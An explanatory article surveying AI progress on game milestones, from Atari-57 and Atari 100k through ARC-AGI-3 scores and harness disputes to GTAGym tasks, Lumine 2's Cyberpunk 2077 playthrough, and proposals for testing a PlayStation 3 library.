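The conditions aren't ideal, because researchers have spent years designing methods around these particular games. They designed Agent57's long-range planning largely for Skiing and Solaris, and its exploration for games like Montezuma's Revenge. Machado and colleagues warned that methods could become fitted to the standard set of 60 games then available. They noted that Bellemare and colleagues had tuned on some games and tested on others, but that later researchers hadn't always done the same.

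MEME or Agent57 would very likely exceed the human reference on most of the remaining games after enough practice. The hard games in Atari-57 are hard for general reasons, such as rare or delayed rewards, and a method that handles them probably handles many similar games elsewhere in the library. But the milestone requires success on every game, so failing on a single game with an unfamiliar difficulty would be enough to miss it.

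Whether AI has mastered Atari therefore depends on which of these claims one means:

| What "mastered" means | Status |
|---|---|
| One method beats the human reference on all of Atari-57, with long separate practice on each game | Met by Agent57 in 2020 |
| The same, with sticky actions to prevent memorising | Met by MEME in 2022 |
| One trained network beats the average human on every game | Not met by Gato or its Atari-only version |
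| An agent beats the human world record on every game | Not met by Agent57 or MEME |
| One method beats a competent human on the entire library of over 500 games | Untested by the results on Atari-57 |

The AI Impacts survey wording, "all Atari games", belongs in the last row if read literally, but most researchers would read it in the sense of the first row.

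## Can AI learn an unfamiliar game as fast as a person?

AI can now learn unfamiliar puzzle games as fast as a person when the games wait for the player to move. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of a set of such games, usually in fewer moves than the typical person who solved them. But in a February 2026 comparison on fast games adapted from commercial titles, people were far ahead of models. On Atari games, programs with two hours of practice can match a human tester on average, but they learn each game from scratch.

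### What people bring to a new game

Agent57 needed years of play to pass the human reference on its hardest Atari games. *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis et al., 2017) tracked people's scores as they learned several Atari games. People played well within minutes, while the best programs of the time needed hundreds of hours. In Frostbite, where the player hops across ice floes to build an igloo, people got a head start from reading the instructions or briefly watching an experienced player. DeepMind's agents had no way to use written instructions or demonstrations.

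People also start with knowledge that the programs lack. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how much this helps. They built a small platform game much like Montezuma's Revenge, with ladders, spikes, a key and a door, and people finished it in about two minutes. They then changed the pictures but kept the rules and layout. One version replaced the key and the spikes with plain blocks of colour to make them unrecognisable. Other versions disguised which parts of the screen were objects, or made identical things look different from each other.

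People took more than 20 minutes when enough of these cues were hidden. Recognising a key mattered less than broader expectations, such as that the screen contains separate objects and that things which look alike behave alike.

People owe much of their speed to what they already know, as Cannell argued when he defended the Atari agent. But 20 minutes is far less than the 38 days of practice that the 2015 agent had on each game. People could also still use some of their knowledge in the disguised game, such as the idea that pressing a key moves something on the screen, so the experiment can't show how much of their remaining advantage comes from learning better and how much from prior knowledge.

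### Two hours of Atari

Atari 100k is a standard test of how quickly an agent learns Atari games. The agent makes 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Each decision lasts four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames, or about 1.9 hours of play, per game. DeepMind's professional tester had two hours of practice, so the human-normalized score compares an agent and a person with similar experience.

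EfficientZero, described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye et al., 2021), was the first agent to pass 100% on this test by both the mean (about 194%) and the median (109%). It learns a model of the game that predicts what will follow each action, then plans by trying out sequences of actions in the model. It needs less practice because it can identify bad moves without making them in the real game.

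BBF (short for "Bigger, Better, Faster") reached a similar level in 2023 without planning ahead. Schwarzer and colleagues gave it a much larger network than DQN's and trained it on each piece of experience many times. Such training tends to fix a network on whatever it saw first, so they periodically reset part of the network and let it relearn from the stored experience. BBF scored just over 100% by the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 successor to EfficientZero, had a higher mean and median than the original.

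These results undermine the common claim that reinforcement learning always needs thousands of times more play than people do. But an AI can have a median score of 109% and still fail at many of the 26 games, and two hours of play is least likely to be enough in the games with the rarest rewards.

The agents also learn differently from people in two ways that the score doesn't reflect. The emulator pauses while the agent trains, so two hours of play can involve many more hours of training on the same stored moments. And an Atari 100k agent starts each of the 26 games from scratch, whereas a person who has learned one maze game will learn the next one faster.

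### Carmack's camera and joystick

John Carmack, the programmer known for the game Doom, runs an AI company called Keen Technologies. In a 2025 talk, he described how his team took Atari research out of the emulator by pointing a camera at the screen and building a device that moves a physical joystick.

Playing on a real console restores difficulties that the emulator removes. The game keeps running while the agent chooses, so by the time the stick moves, the picture the agent based its decision on is several frames old. The agent also has to work out which of its earlier actions produced what it sees now, and to read the score from the camera picture. A method that does well on Atari 100k may still be unable to handle any of these difficulties.

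Carmack was also interested in what happens when a single agent learns several games one after another. Training on a second game changes the same connections that store the first, so a neural network can lose its old skill as it gains a new one (a problem called catastrophic forgetting). People may get rusty, but they don't usually forget how to play Pong after an afternoon of Breakout. To learn a console's library, an agent would need to keep its old skills and use them to learn the next game faster, and separate two-hour tests don't measure either ability.

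### Testing on unseen games

Kamradt (2025) said in *Measuring AGI* that Agent57 and MuZero had shown AI could beat about 50 known games with unlimited training. He wanted to know whether AI could beat 100 games that neither the system nor its developers had ever seen. Kamradt is president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded to test whether AI can learn new skills as efficiently as people.

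The General Video Game Playing Competition, which Togelius helped to design, had already added a track for learning programs in 2017, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues, 2018) reports that it attracted only a few simple entries. Torrado and colleagues trained standard algorithms separately on eight arcade-style games for a million frames per game, which is about 11 hours of practice at the games' 25 frames a second. The algorithms learned most of the games, but they had far more time than a person would need.

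The AI GameStore, the collection of 100 rebuilt phone and PC games, avoids that problem by giving everyone two minutes. Ying and colleagues began with 7,500 entries from the App Store's charts in 15 countries, plus 500 independent games from Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5, then used a language model to pick those that would work as short browser games with a score. People who compared clips of the rebuilt and original games rated the similarity of their mechanics at about 86 out of 100, against 17 for unrelated games.

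Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people online, and each played ten games once. Only ten or eleven people played each game, so the human median for any single game is rough, though this matters less across 100 games. Each model played every game three times, with a description of the game, recent screenshots and a scratchpad for its own notes.

The best model's results, 8.5% overall, varied widely between games. On games where models made any progress, they typically reached 10–30% of the human score. They beat the median person on a handful of easy games where carrying out a simple strategy quickly was enough. In the ten games that Ying and colleagues released publicly, people's scores rose steadily through the two minutes, while the models' scores often stalled early.

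The scores of the top six of the seven models didn't differ significantly, although the six came from several companies and included both small, cheap models and large ones. That suggests a weakness common to the models of the time. But the strongest models tested, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were all much older than GPT-6 Astra, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models could do by September.

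### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, the test Kamradt had announced, came out in March 2026. It consists of 135 puzzle games made by the foundation's studio. Of these, 25 are public games for demonstration, 55 are held back for testing commercial models, and 55 are held back for a competition.

The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. No instructions explain the rules or the goal. The designers also avoided letters, numbers, familiar objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". This makes the task similar to the disguised version of Dubey and colleagues' platform game, except that people can still see which things are objects.

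*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, describes two checks on the games. Random play should not solve a level more than once in 10,000 tries, although the designers allowed exceptions for the easy first levels. To check that two games were different enough, the designers compared the shortest program that could solve both with two separate solutions joined together. If the shared program was less than half as long, the games were probably too similar. Console libraries include many sequels and are not checked for similarity in this way.

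The score depends on how many actions the AI needs on its first attempt. For each level that it completes,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

where the human figure is roughly the median among the people who completed that level. Beating the human figure earns only a little extra. If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it scores 25%, and if it needs 100 it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so that in a five-level game the last level has five times the weight of the first. The average across all games is the final score.

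The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that each game is solvable by some ordinary people on a first try, though a typical person would not solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted it only if at least two of them completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible because a tester who gives up on a game halfway loses most of its points.

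### From half a percent to nearly everything

These are results on the 55 games kept back for commercial models:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

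The harness is the software that feeds a model the screen, stores its notes and passes on its actions. On the Standard harness alone, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten before. In 2025, Kamradt said he expected the new test to last years, not decades.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggests that Astra's score of 62.7% comes closer to reflecting human-level play in about 63% of the games and no progress in the others. Astra could also have earned that score by completing every level with about 26% more actions than people. The foundation had expected AI to solve games but need many more actions than people. It found instead that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

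Measured by the number of actions used, Astra learned these games faster than people did when it ran with the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting. It used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The human median leaves out everyone who failed the level, so Astra was compared with the more successful players.

Astra's notes show part of how it learns. For each game, it invented a compact shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In one game, it listed the lengths of several coloured mechanisms and the order in which to extend and shorten them. Unlike DQN's network, Astra's doesn't need to change while it plays, because the model can put what it learns into words and symbols and reason from them.

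### What the gap between the harnesses means

The Standard harness makes models rely on the notes they choose to write. According to OpenAI, the official set-up in July kept a model's past moves and short notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most about 42 screens. A person in that position would have to work out the game again before each move, from a partial record.

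OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises the older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The Provider Adapter gives Astra the same two settings.

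The foundation originally said that its official leaderboard would use no harness, because a future general AI shouldn't need outside help designed for the task. The Decoder reports that Chollet later accepted general settings available to every customer, but still objected to harnesses built for this test or containing knowledge of its format. He conceded that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

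Even with a summary of earlier moves, Astra still had to discover what a game was about. People also keep their thoughts from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter is the fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike.

Comparing scores from different harnesses gives a misleading picture of progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which The Next Web had also used in its own coverage. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

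Memory made more difference to Astra than extra reasoning did. With its reasoning setting at "none", it scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best score on the Standard harness with the setting at maximum. So Astra's failures on the Standard harness mostly reflect how poorly it keeps track of a long game when it has only its visible notes, and they are weak evidence of whether it can work out the rules of a new game.

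Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness built for the test. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and then plan with it. They report 99% with two Claude models, but ARC Prize hasn't verified this. If the first model scored below 80 on a game, they also ran a second model and kept the better result, which a person facing the game for the first time couldn't do. The public games are also easier, and anyone designing a harness can study them beforehand.

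In the foundation's own trials, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Developers built the trial harnesses using three public games, and the harnesses helped greatly on some other games but not at all on the rest.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

The strongest doubt is that ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions an AI takes in a game, but not the training that came before. A company could generate thousands of similar puzzle games and train a model on them, so that the hidden games would no longer be unfamiliar. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not the companies intended it. In one of those tests, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched number codes to colours, although nobody had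 told it what the numbers stood for or which test it was taking.

The foundation tried to prevent a repeat by making the hidden games different from the public ones. This probably works against memorising particular games, but less well against general practice at silent puzzles on a 64 × 64 grid. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, such practice should count against the model, but nobody outside the companies can easily measure it, and there is no obvious way to compare it with a person's lifetime of experience.

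It is also unclear how much of the early failure came from reasoning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, using short strings of characters instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games in March, cleared every level of the five text games without being given the rules. The model may therefore have been able to discover hidden rules in March but had trouble with the grid. This is only a rough comparison, because some of the original puzzles depend on space and can't be turned into text, and the public games are easier than the hidden ones.

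*ARC-AGI-3* argues instead that reading the screen wasn't what held models back, citing Opus 4.6's rise from 0% to 97.1%. But the Duke harness also let the model run code on its history, which may have helped it read the grids, so both findings could be right. Either way, some of the improvement between March and September may come from better perception and memory rather than faster learning.

Astra cost far more per game than the human testers, although cost matters less for the question of learning speed. Astra's best run on the Provider Adapter cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

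### From puzzle grids to a console library

ARC-AGI-3 games lack most of what makes a console game hard to play. A typical PlayStation 3 image has 225 times as many pixels as an ARC-AGI-3 grid has cells. The models also receive the grid as text, which the Grand Theft Auto V milestone would not allow because it requires playing from pixels alone.

The larger difference between ARC-AGI-3 and console games is time. People's successful attempts at ARC-AGI-3 games took a median of eight minutes, so the thirty-hour story of Grand Theft Auto V is more than 200 times as long. The puzzles also wait however long the model takes to think, whereas in a car chase a correct plan is useless if it comes ten seconds late. The AI GameStore's games are closer to console games in this respect, although the models played even those with pauses.

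ARC-AGI-3 games also have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, as ARC Prize points out. In a modern game, other characters react to the player in ways that are hard to predict, and the player often chooses between several goals. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general AI.

In some ways, though, a console game might be easier for a language model to learn than the games in ARC-AGI-3, which deliberately leave out words and familiar objects. Console games are full of instructions, keys that open doors and cars that behave like real ones, and models are trained on a great deal of text about such things. In an example OpenAI cites, Ethan Mollick showed GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is turn-based, and it is a sequel to a popular game, so the training data may already have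 covered much of its strategy.

Astra's success doesn't solve Carmack's problem of learning games in sequence either. The test harness lets it carry notes through one game, but playing doesn't change its network. Without some lasting memory, it would start its hundredth game with no benefit from the previous ninety-nine. It could still do well, because it starts with far more knowledge than an Atari agent. But people get better at picking up new games as they play through a console library, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether an AI does too.

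## How far AI has got with Grand Theft Auto V and other modern console games

By December 2026, an AI had finished the main stories of two big-budget games, Cyberpunk 2077 and Marvel's Spider-Man 2, from the screen image alone. Both are newer than Grand Theft Auto V and make similar demands on a player, though nobody appears to have published a complete playthrough of Grand Theft Auto V by an AI playing that way. The AI seems to have trained on recordings of both games it finished, so the result is better evidence that it can play a familiar game than that it can learn a new one.

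### Early projects in Grand Theft Auto V

Most early AI projects in Grand Theft Auto V were about driving. The game has traffic and road markings, so researchers could use it to develop self-driving cars without putting one on a road. *Beyond Grand Theft Auto V for Training, Testing and Enhancing Deep Learning* (Martinez, 2018) used the game to generate over 480,000 labelled images of highway driving. Networks trained on these images learned to detect the distance to the car ahead, the lane markings and the driving angle, a small part of what playing the game involves.

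*Using Python programming to Play Grand Theft Auto 5*, an open-source project, follows the milestone's pixels-only rule. Its program takes images from the desktop and returns key presses, without using the game's code. It learns by imitation: the software records what a player sees and presses, and a network learns to predict the keys from the image. Users have to balance the recordings before training, presumably because drivers hold down the accelerator most of the time and a network could score well by always predicting that key.

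Digital Trends reported on Charles, another driving agent that worked from the screen, when its developers streamed its attempts live on Twitch. A similar network drove in Grand Theft Auto: Vice City, an earlier game in the series. According to the forum post *Grand Theft Auto Vice City*, the network learned from 11,000 images and picked the right control for 75% of the images held back for testing. These agents could drive around a city but weren't trying to complete missions.

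OpenAI's Universe project of 2016–2017 was more ambitious. It was meant to let AI programs use a large collection of games, including Grand Theft Auto V, as well as websites and other software, through the screen, keyboard and mouse, as people do. Universe didn't last. OpenAI seemed to have abandoned it when the Vice City developer suggested the driving network as a possible replacement.

Other researchers got more varied behaviour by dropping the pixels-only rule. *Octopus* (2023) describes an agent that looks at images of the game but acts by writing short programs. The researchers prepared 25 tasks, such as getting a pet dog into the car or steering a boat toward the coast. Success at these tasks wouldn't count toward the milestone, because a library called Script Hook V lets the programs read and set the game's own data, including the coordinates of characters and objects.

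The most misleading headlines concern networks that imitate the game. In 2021 Harrison Kinsley and Daniel Kukieła trained a network on recordings of one short stretch of highway until it could generate the next image from the player's controls. PC Gamer's *This is Grand Theft Auto as made by AI* describes a blurred but drivable road, on which a police car once split in two when the player hit it. GamesRadar+'s *Grand Theft Auto V is now playable inside of an AI* is a fair headline, but a person plays the game and the AI generates its images.

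### The missions, taken apart

Good evidence on the missions themselves came only in November 2026. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used walkthrough videos to split 75 main-story missions into stages, such as reaching a rooftop or stopping a fleeing van, and turned these into 150 short tasks. It recreated 103 of the tasks in a different 3D engine that runs in a web browser, with simpler characters and a different street layout. The other 47 are shooting tasks that use still images from the game.

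In the version closest to real play, the model's only instruction is the goal shown in the first screenshot. It then receives screenshots and replies with key presses and mouse movements, holding each key for up to one second. When the history gets long, a general-purpose harness summarises the older part. The software that marks the tasks reads the engine's data, which is never shown to the model.

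GPT-6 Astra, the best of the six models, completed 70.9% of the tasks, against 89.8% for people. The average hides large differences between kinds of task:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to a destination | 100% | 100% |
| Following a moving target | 94% | 100% |
| Sniping | 81% | 96% |
| Shooting | 74% | 89% |
| Driving to a destination | 72% | 90% |
| Stopping a moving vehicle | 41% | 82% |
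| Evading pursuers | 25% | 81% |
| Flying | 8% | 46% |

Astra did as well as people when it could take its time, but much worse than them when something was moving fast. Chen and colleagues sorted the first mistake in each failed or troubled attempt by type. Almost two-thirds were control errors, such as holding a key too long or correcting a descent too late. The rest were errors in reading the screen or planning. In the flying tasks, a model would find the runway but land too hard.

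Memory helped with some of this. Astra stopped 41% of the moving vehicles with the harness, though this varied a lot between runs, compared with 5% without it. In one chase, Astra used its record of a failed approach to try another. But summaries can also preserve errors. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, correctly identified its goal as reaching a rooftop, but its summary of the history replaced this with a driving goal.

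All of these scores come from a game that pauses while the model computes its next action. When Chen and colleagues removed the pauses on the 3D tasks for GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, its success rate fell from 62.1% to 39.8%. It still completed every walking task but failed every task that involved following, stopping or evading someone. Grand Theft Auto V has many such tasks and runs without pausing, so these models would do much worse in the game than their paused scores suggest.

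A player who fails a stage of a mission can usually try again from a checkpoint, so a model can finish missions that it would rarely get through in one go. If a mission has five stages and a model passes each one 71% of the time, it passes all five in a row only about 18% of the time, but it needs just 1.4 attempts per stage on average. A stage with an 8% success rate takes about 12 attempts. Only a stage that the model can never pass would stop the story, so whether an AI can finish the game depends on its worst compulsory task and hardly at all on its average success rate. The model could get past even that stage by skipping it, because Grand Theft Auto V offers to skip part of a mission after the player has failed it three times. A milestone based on finishing the game therefore needs to specify in advance whether skipping is allowed.

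### Attempts in the original games

Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model and one of the weakest in their comparison, on 100 tasks in the real Grand Theft Auto V. It completed 15. After reinforcement learning on 50 generated walking routes in the rebuilt city, it completed 23. This suggests that practice in a rough copy can carry over to the real game, although with only 100 tasks the gain of eight could partly be luck. Completing 23% of the tasks is also far from playing the game through to the end.

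Two amateur experiments with stronger models also failed. In September 2026 the researcher Yuntian Deng had Astra attempt Demolition Man, a notorious mission in Vice City in which the player has to fly a toy helicopter around a building site and place four bombs before time runs out. PlayGround.ru's *Нейросеть GPT-6 Astra попыталась пройти знаменитую миссию с вертолетиком* reports that Astra couldn't control the helicopter in real time, so it began pausing the game to study a screenshot and plan a movement, then unpausing for a moment to carry it out. It still placed only one bomb before the helicopter clipped a wall and blew up.

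Plenty of people have failed that mission too, so one attempt doesn't show much about how Astra compares with them. The failure is consistent with the poor flying scores in the rebuilt tasks. Pausing was a clever response to being too slow, and human players can do the same.

The other experiment used Claude in Grand Theft Auto IV. According to *Разработчик обучил ИИ-агента Claude играть в GTA 4*, a Russian news report from November 2026, a Reddit user gave the model a keyboard, a mouse, a gamepad and a view of the screen. Claude could travel to a point on the map but kept running into walls, cars and pedestrians, and it didn't play the story. The harness also helped it with a profile for each game that explained what the minimap looks like and how to turn the camera.

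### Agents trained on many games

General-purpose language models play these games poorly, partly because their developers trained them for other things. Models trained specifically to play games have got much further.

This work began in 2024 with Cradle, a harness that gave an ordinary model modules for planning, memory and reflecting on its mistakes. Cradle made progress in the main story of Red Dead Redemption 2, a huge Western from the studio behind Grand Theft Auto. Tan's conference slides, *CRADLE*, refer back to Universe and describe the aim as an agent that can learn any computer task from the screen and sound, using the keyboard and mouse. But each decision required a slow call to a large model, so the agent had to pause the game while it waited. That rules out games that can't be paused, and makes it hard to react quickly in the rest.

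Anthropic and others have streamed language models playing Pokémon since 2025. The models don't have to react in real time, because the game waits for the player's input. The runs last a very long time, but they are weak evidence about modern console games because the early Pokémon games have simple graphics, few buttons and many online guides. Some of the software connecting the models to the game also gave them facts from its memory.

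Training a model on recorded play removes much of the delay, because the model can learn to act without reasoning about every step. *Game-TARS* describes a model from the Chinese company ByteDance that reasons only at some steps. It learned from over 500 billion tokens (the small units into which a model divides text and images) from games, websites and ordinary computer use. Every action was a keyboard or mouse input, so the developers could combine recordings from very different programs.

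Learning from recordings has a characteristic fault called causal confusion. People usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a model can predict most of a player's actions by repeating the last one, without using what is on the screen. Such a model does well on recordings but fails in the game, for example by driving straight on at a bend. ByteDance's developers changed the training to reduce this, and the balancing step in the amateur driving project probably served a similar purpose.

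NVIDIA's *NitroGen* (2026) describes a model trained on 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos from more than 1,000 games, with software that automatically worked out what the player had pressed. On games it hadn't seen, the model completed up to 52% more tasks than models trained from scratch. That is a relative gain, so it could mean completing about 30% of tasks instead of 20%. The comparison appears to measure how much earlier training helps a model learn a new game, rather than how well it plays on a first attempt.

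DeepMind built SIMA 2 to follow a person's instructions in many 3D worlds, not to finish a game alone, but its inputs and outputs fit the milestone well. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent receives 1280 × 720 video, about the resolution of a PlayStation 3 game, and no internal data. It outputs text, which software converts into mouse movements and presses of any of 96 keys. *Player-1* (2026) adds that SIMA 2 was trained first on examples and then by reinforcement learning during play, and that it also improved itself in worlds generated by another AI, Genie 3.

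ByteDance's Lumine, from November 2025, was the first of these agents to keep up with people through hours of story. It trained mainly on Genshin Impact, a large fantasy game, and completed five hours of the game's main story. Hussey notes in a blog post that Lumine finished the first act in 56 minutes, compared with 53 for expert players and 78 for novices. The act was in its training data, so this result shows how well it plays a game it has already practised.

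Lumine also played Wuthering Waves, a similar fantasy game absent from its training. The game came out after the training data cutoff of Lumine's base model, so Lumine is unlikely to have been trained on guides to it. *Lumine* (2025) reports that the agent finished the first two missions in 107 minutes, while people new to the game took 101 on average. It sometimes pressed E when the on-screen instruction was to press F, apparently because of the game's unusual lettering.

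This is the best result described here for a modern game that an AI had neither practised nor read about. But it covers less than the first two hours of the game, when designers explain everything. Wuthering Waves also closely resembles Genshin Impact, so human players who know one would find the other easy to pick up.

Game companies have begun similar work. In November, Sada (2026) reported in *miHoYo develops AI model that can play complex games* that the maker of Genshin Impact had worked with two universities to develop its own model, which uses a mouse and keyboard to play games such as miHoYo's Honkai: Star Rail. A publisher has an advantage when it trains an AI on its own games, so such results will need checking on games from other companies.

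### The first finished stories

*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reports that Lumine's successor completed the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and that of Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23 hours. The agent played in real time, taking pixels as input and using a keyboard and mouse. As far as its developers know, no AI had finished the main story of a modern big-budget game before.

Cyberpunk 2077 is probably the closest well-known substitute for Grand Theft Auto V. Both are crime stories set in a big city, with a similar mix of driving, shooting and missions. If an AI can finish one after training on it, there is little reason to think the other is out of reach. The weakest version of the Grand Theft Auto V milestone, which allows unlimited practice on the game itself, should now count as nearly met.

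Lumine 2 is surprisingly small and runs on a single high-end graphics card in a home computer, while the same computer also runs the game. According to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), its developers, led by Weihao Tan, who had also worked on Cradle, started from an open model called Qwen3.5-9B and trained it on 256 graphics processors. The training data came to over 10,000 hours of play from 134 games, or about 75 hours per game, whereas OpenAI Five had 45,000 years of practice on one game. Lumine 2 needed far less because it learned from recorded play and started from a model that already understood images and text.

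It also has very little memory. According to HeadTopics' *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる。でも性能は作品によりけり、結構ドジな一面も*, a Japanese summary of a report on the gaming site AUTOMATON, the agent keeps up to 24 seconds of images and at most 15 notes about earlier actions and thoughts, with the notes covering several minutes. It plans its key presses a fifth of a second at a time.

So an AI can finish a 24-hour story while remembering only the last few minutes of it. The game makes this possible by listing the current mission, marking the destination on the map and saving the money and equipment collected so far. A long story therefore tests long-term memory much less than its length suggests, which weakens one of the main reasons for preferring PlayStation 3 games to Atari games as a test. A game with fewer reminders would be harder. Zou reports that most of the agent's recurring failures involve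 memory and learning during play, and that control of movement is no longer the main problem.

Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite with general-purpose models, which mostly made mistakes in control. The two findings are consistent if control comes from practice, because Lumine 2 had thousands of hours of practice and GPT-6 Astra presumably had much less. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that it is very good at working out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles. An AI with both strengths could be far better at new console games than either model, but combining them may be difficult because careful reasoning takes time.

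Faisal compares the 23.7 hours with an average of 27.3 for human players, taken from the website HowLongToBeat. The agent took 13% less time, but the comparison is weak because the site's times come from its users, and many players spend time exploring the city. A finishing time also doesn't show how often a player died and reloaded, or which difficulty setting they used. According to AUTOMATON's headline, performance varied between games and the agent could be rather clumsy.

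The evidence on unfamiliar games is more limited. Lumine 2 finished the story of Phantom Liberty, a Cyberpunk 2077 expansion deliberately left out of its training recordings. The expansion has new missions but the same controls, weapons and rules, so this resembles playing new levels of a known game. It also came out in 2023, so the underlying language model may well have been trained on guides to it. The agent made hours of progress in games that were new to it, such as Honkai: Star Rail, but Zou doesn't list any of them as finished.

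Training for one skill can also make an agent worse at another. HeadTopics describes tests of five skills: close combat, shooting, driving, finding the way and using menus. All five improved during the main stage of training. A later stage further improved performance on most tasks but lowered the shooting score. This is a minor problem with 134 games, but an agent trained on many hundreds might face many such conflicts.

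The developers have released the model, the gameplay data and the software that runs the model, so other researchers can check the playthroughs and try the agent on Grand Theft Auto V. A full playthrough of that game may come soon.

### Testing the PlayStation 3 library

Nobody appears to have tested an AI on the PlayStation 3 library. Such a test is possible, but the testers would have to decide several things the milestone doesn't specify.

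They would need a way to run the games, such as RPCS3, a free emulator that lets an ordinary computer run PlayStation 3 software. According to Slashdot's *PS3 Emulator Will Now Boot Every Game Ever Released On the Console*, RPCS3's developers had tracked over 6,000 games and programs by October 2021, and all of them at least started. Of these, 63.53% were playable, 30.53% reached the game itself but had serious faults, and the rest stopped at the introduction or earlier. The playable share has probably risen since then, but the games that an emulator can't run properly aren't a random selection and may be the ones that demanded the most from the console.

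If testers drew only from the games that were playable in 2021, an AI that passed them all could still fail on the other 36% of the library. Testers could instead use real consoles, with a set-up like Carmack's camera and mechanical joystick. Real consoles run every game but are awkward to operate in large numbers.

The games should run at normal speed without waiting for the AI. The results of Chen and colleagues show how much better a slow model does when the game pauses for it. Banning the pause button would be unfair, since people use it too. A reasonable compromise is to let the AI pause where the game allows it, but count the paused time toward its total. Deng's helicopter experiment would then have used up its allotted time quickly. Games that only work online would have to be removed from the draw if their servers have closed.

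Success is harder to define, because many of the games have no score. Testers could count reaching the credits as success in a story game, and winning a season as success in a sports game. But one game takes 8 hours to finish and another takes 80, and some have no end. A more uniform rule is to have people play each game for a fixed time, say 20 hours, and record how far they get. The AI passes if it gets at least as far as an agreed share of those players. The testers' software could measure progress by reading the console's memory, as long as the AI can't read it too. Where that is impractical, judges could compare recordings without knowing which player was the AI.

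Partial progress in a game doesn't necessarily show skill, since a player can make some of it by accident. *AutoPILOT* (2026) measured this in a set of real-time game tasks. An agent that did nothing won none of them and on average got 3% of the way through a task. An agent that pressed buttons at random won 5.8% and got about a quarter of the way, so a model that gets that far may have learned nothing.

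People and AI should also get the same amount of practice. If a person gets 20 hours, the AI should get 20 hours on one copy of the game, with only the saved positions the game offers. Testers could recruit people who play games regularly but haven't played the ones in the draw. Experience with other games is fair for both, although an AI's developers may have given it more hours of recorded play than any person could watch.

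Guides and recordings in the training data are the hardest problem. The programmer vjeux has tried to write rules that address this for a contest offering $10,000 to the first AI to win Gambonanza, a card-and-chess game, using only pixels and a mouse. Entrants may prepare any software before the game starts, as long as it contains nothing specific to the game. The AI may look up how to build a chess program, but not how to beat Gambonanza. If the game's strategies end up in AI models' training data, vjeux can switch to a similar game.

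That last rule wouldn't help with a fixed library. Testers could ask developers to remove everything about PlayStation 3 games from the training data, but this would be hard to do thoroughly and harder to verify. They could estimate how much that data helps by comparing famous games with obscure ones of the same type. If the AI does much better on the famous games, and people new to both don't, it is probably relying on guides. Testers could also alter the games, for example by moving objectives or changing what the buttons do.

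Playing the entire library would take too long, so testers would draw games at random. Suppose the AI would fail on a share f of the library. The chance that it passes all n games in the draw is

(1 − f)ⁿ

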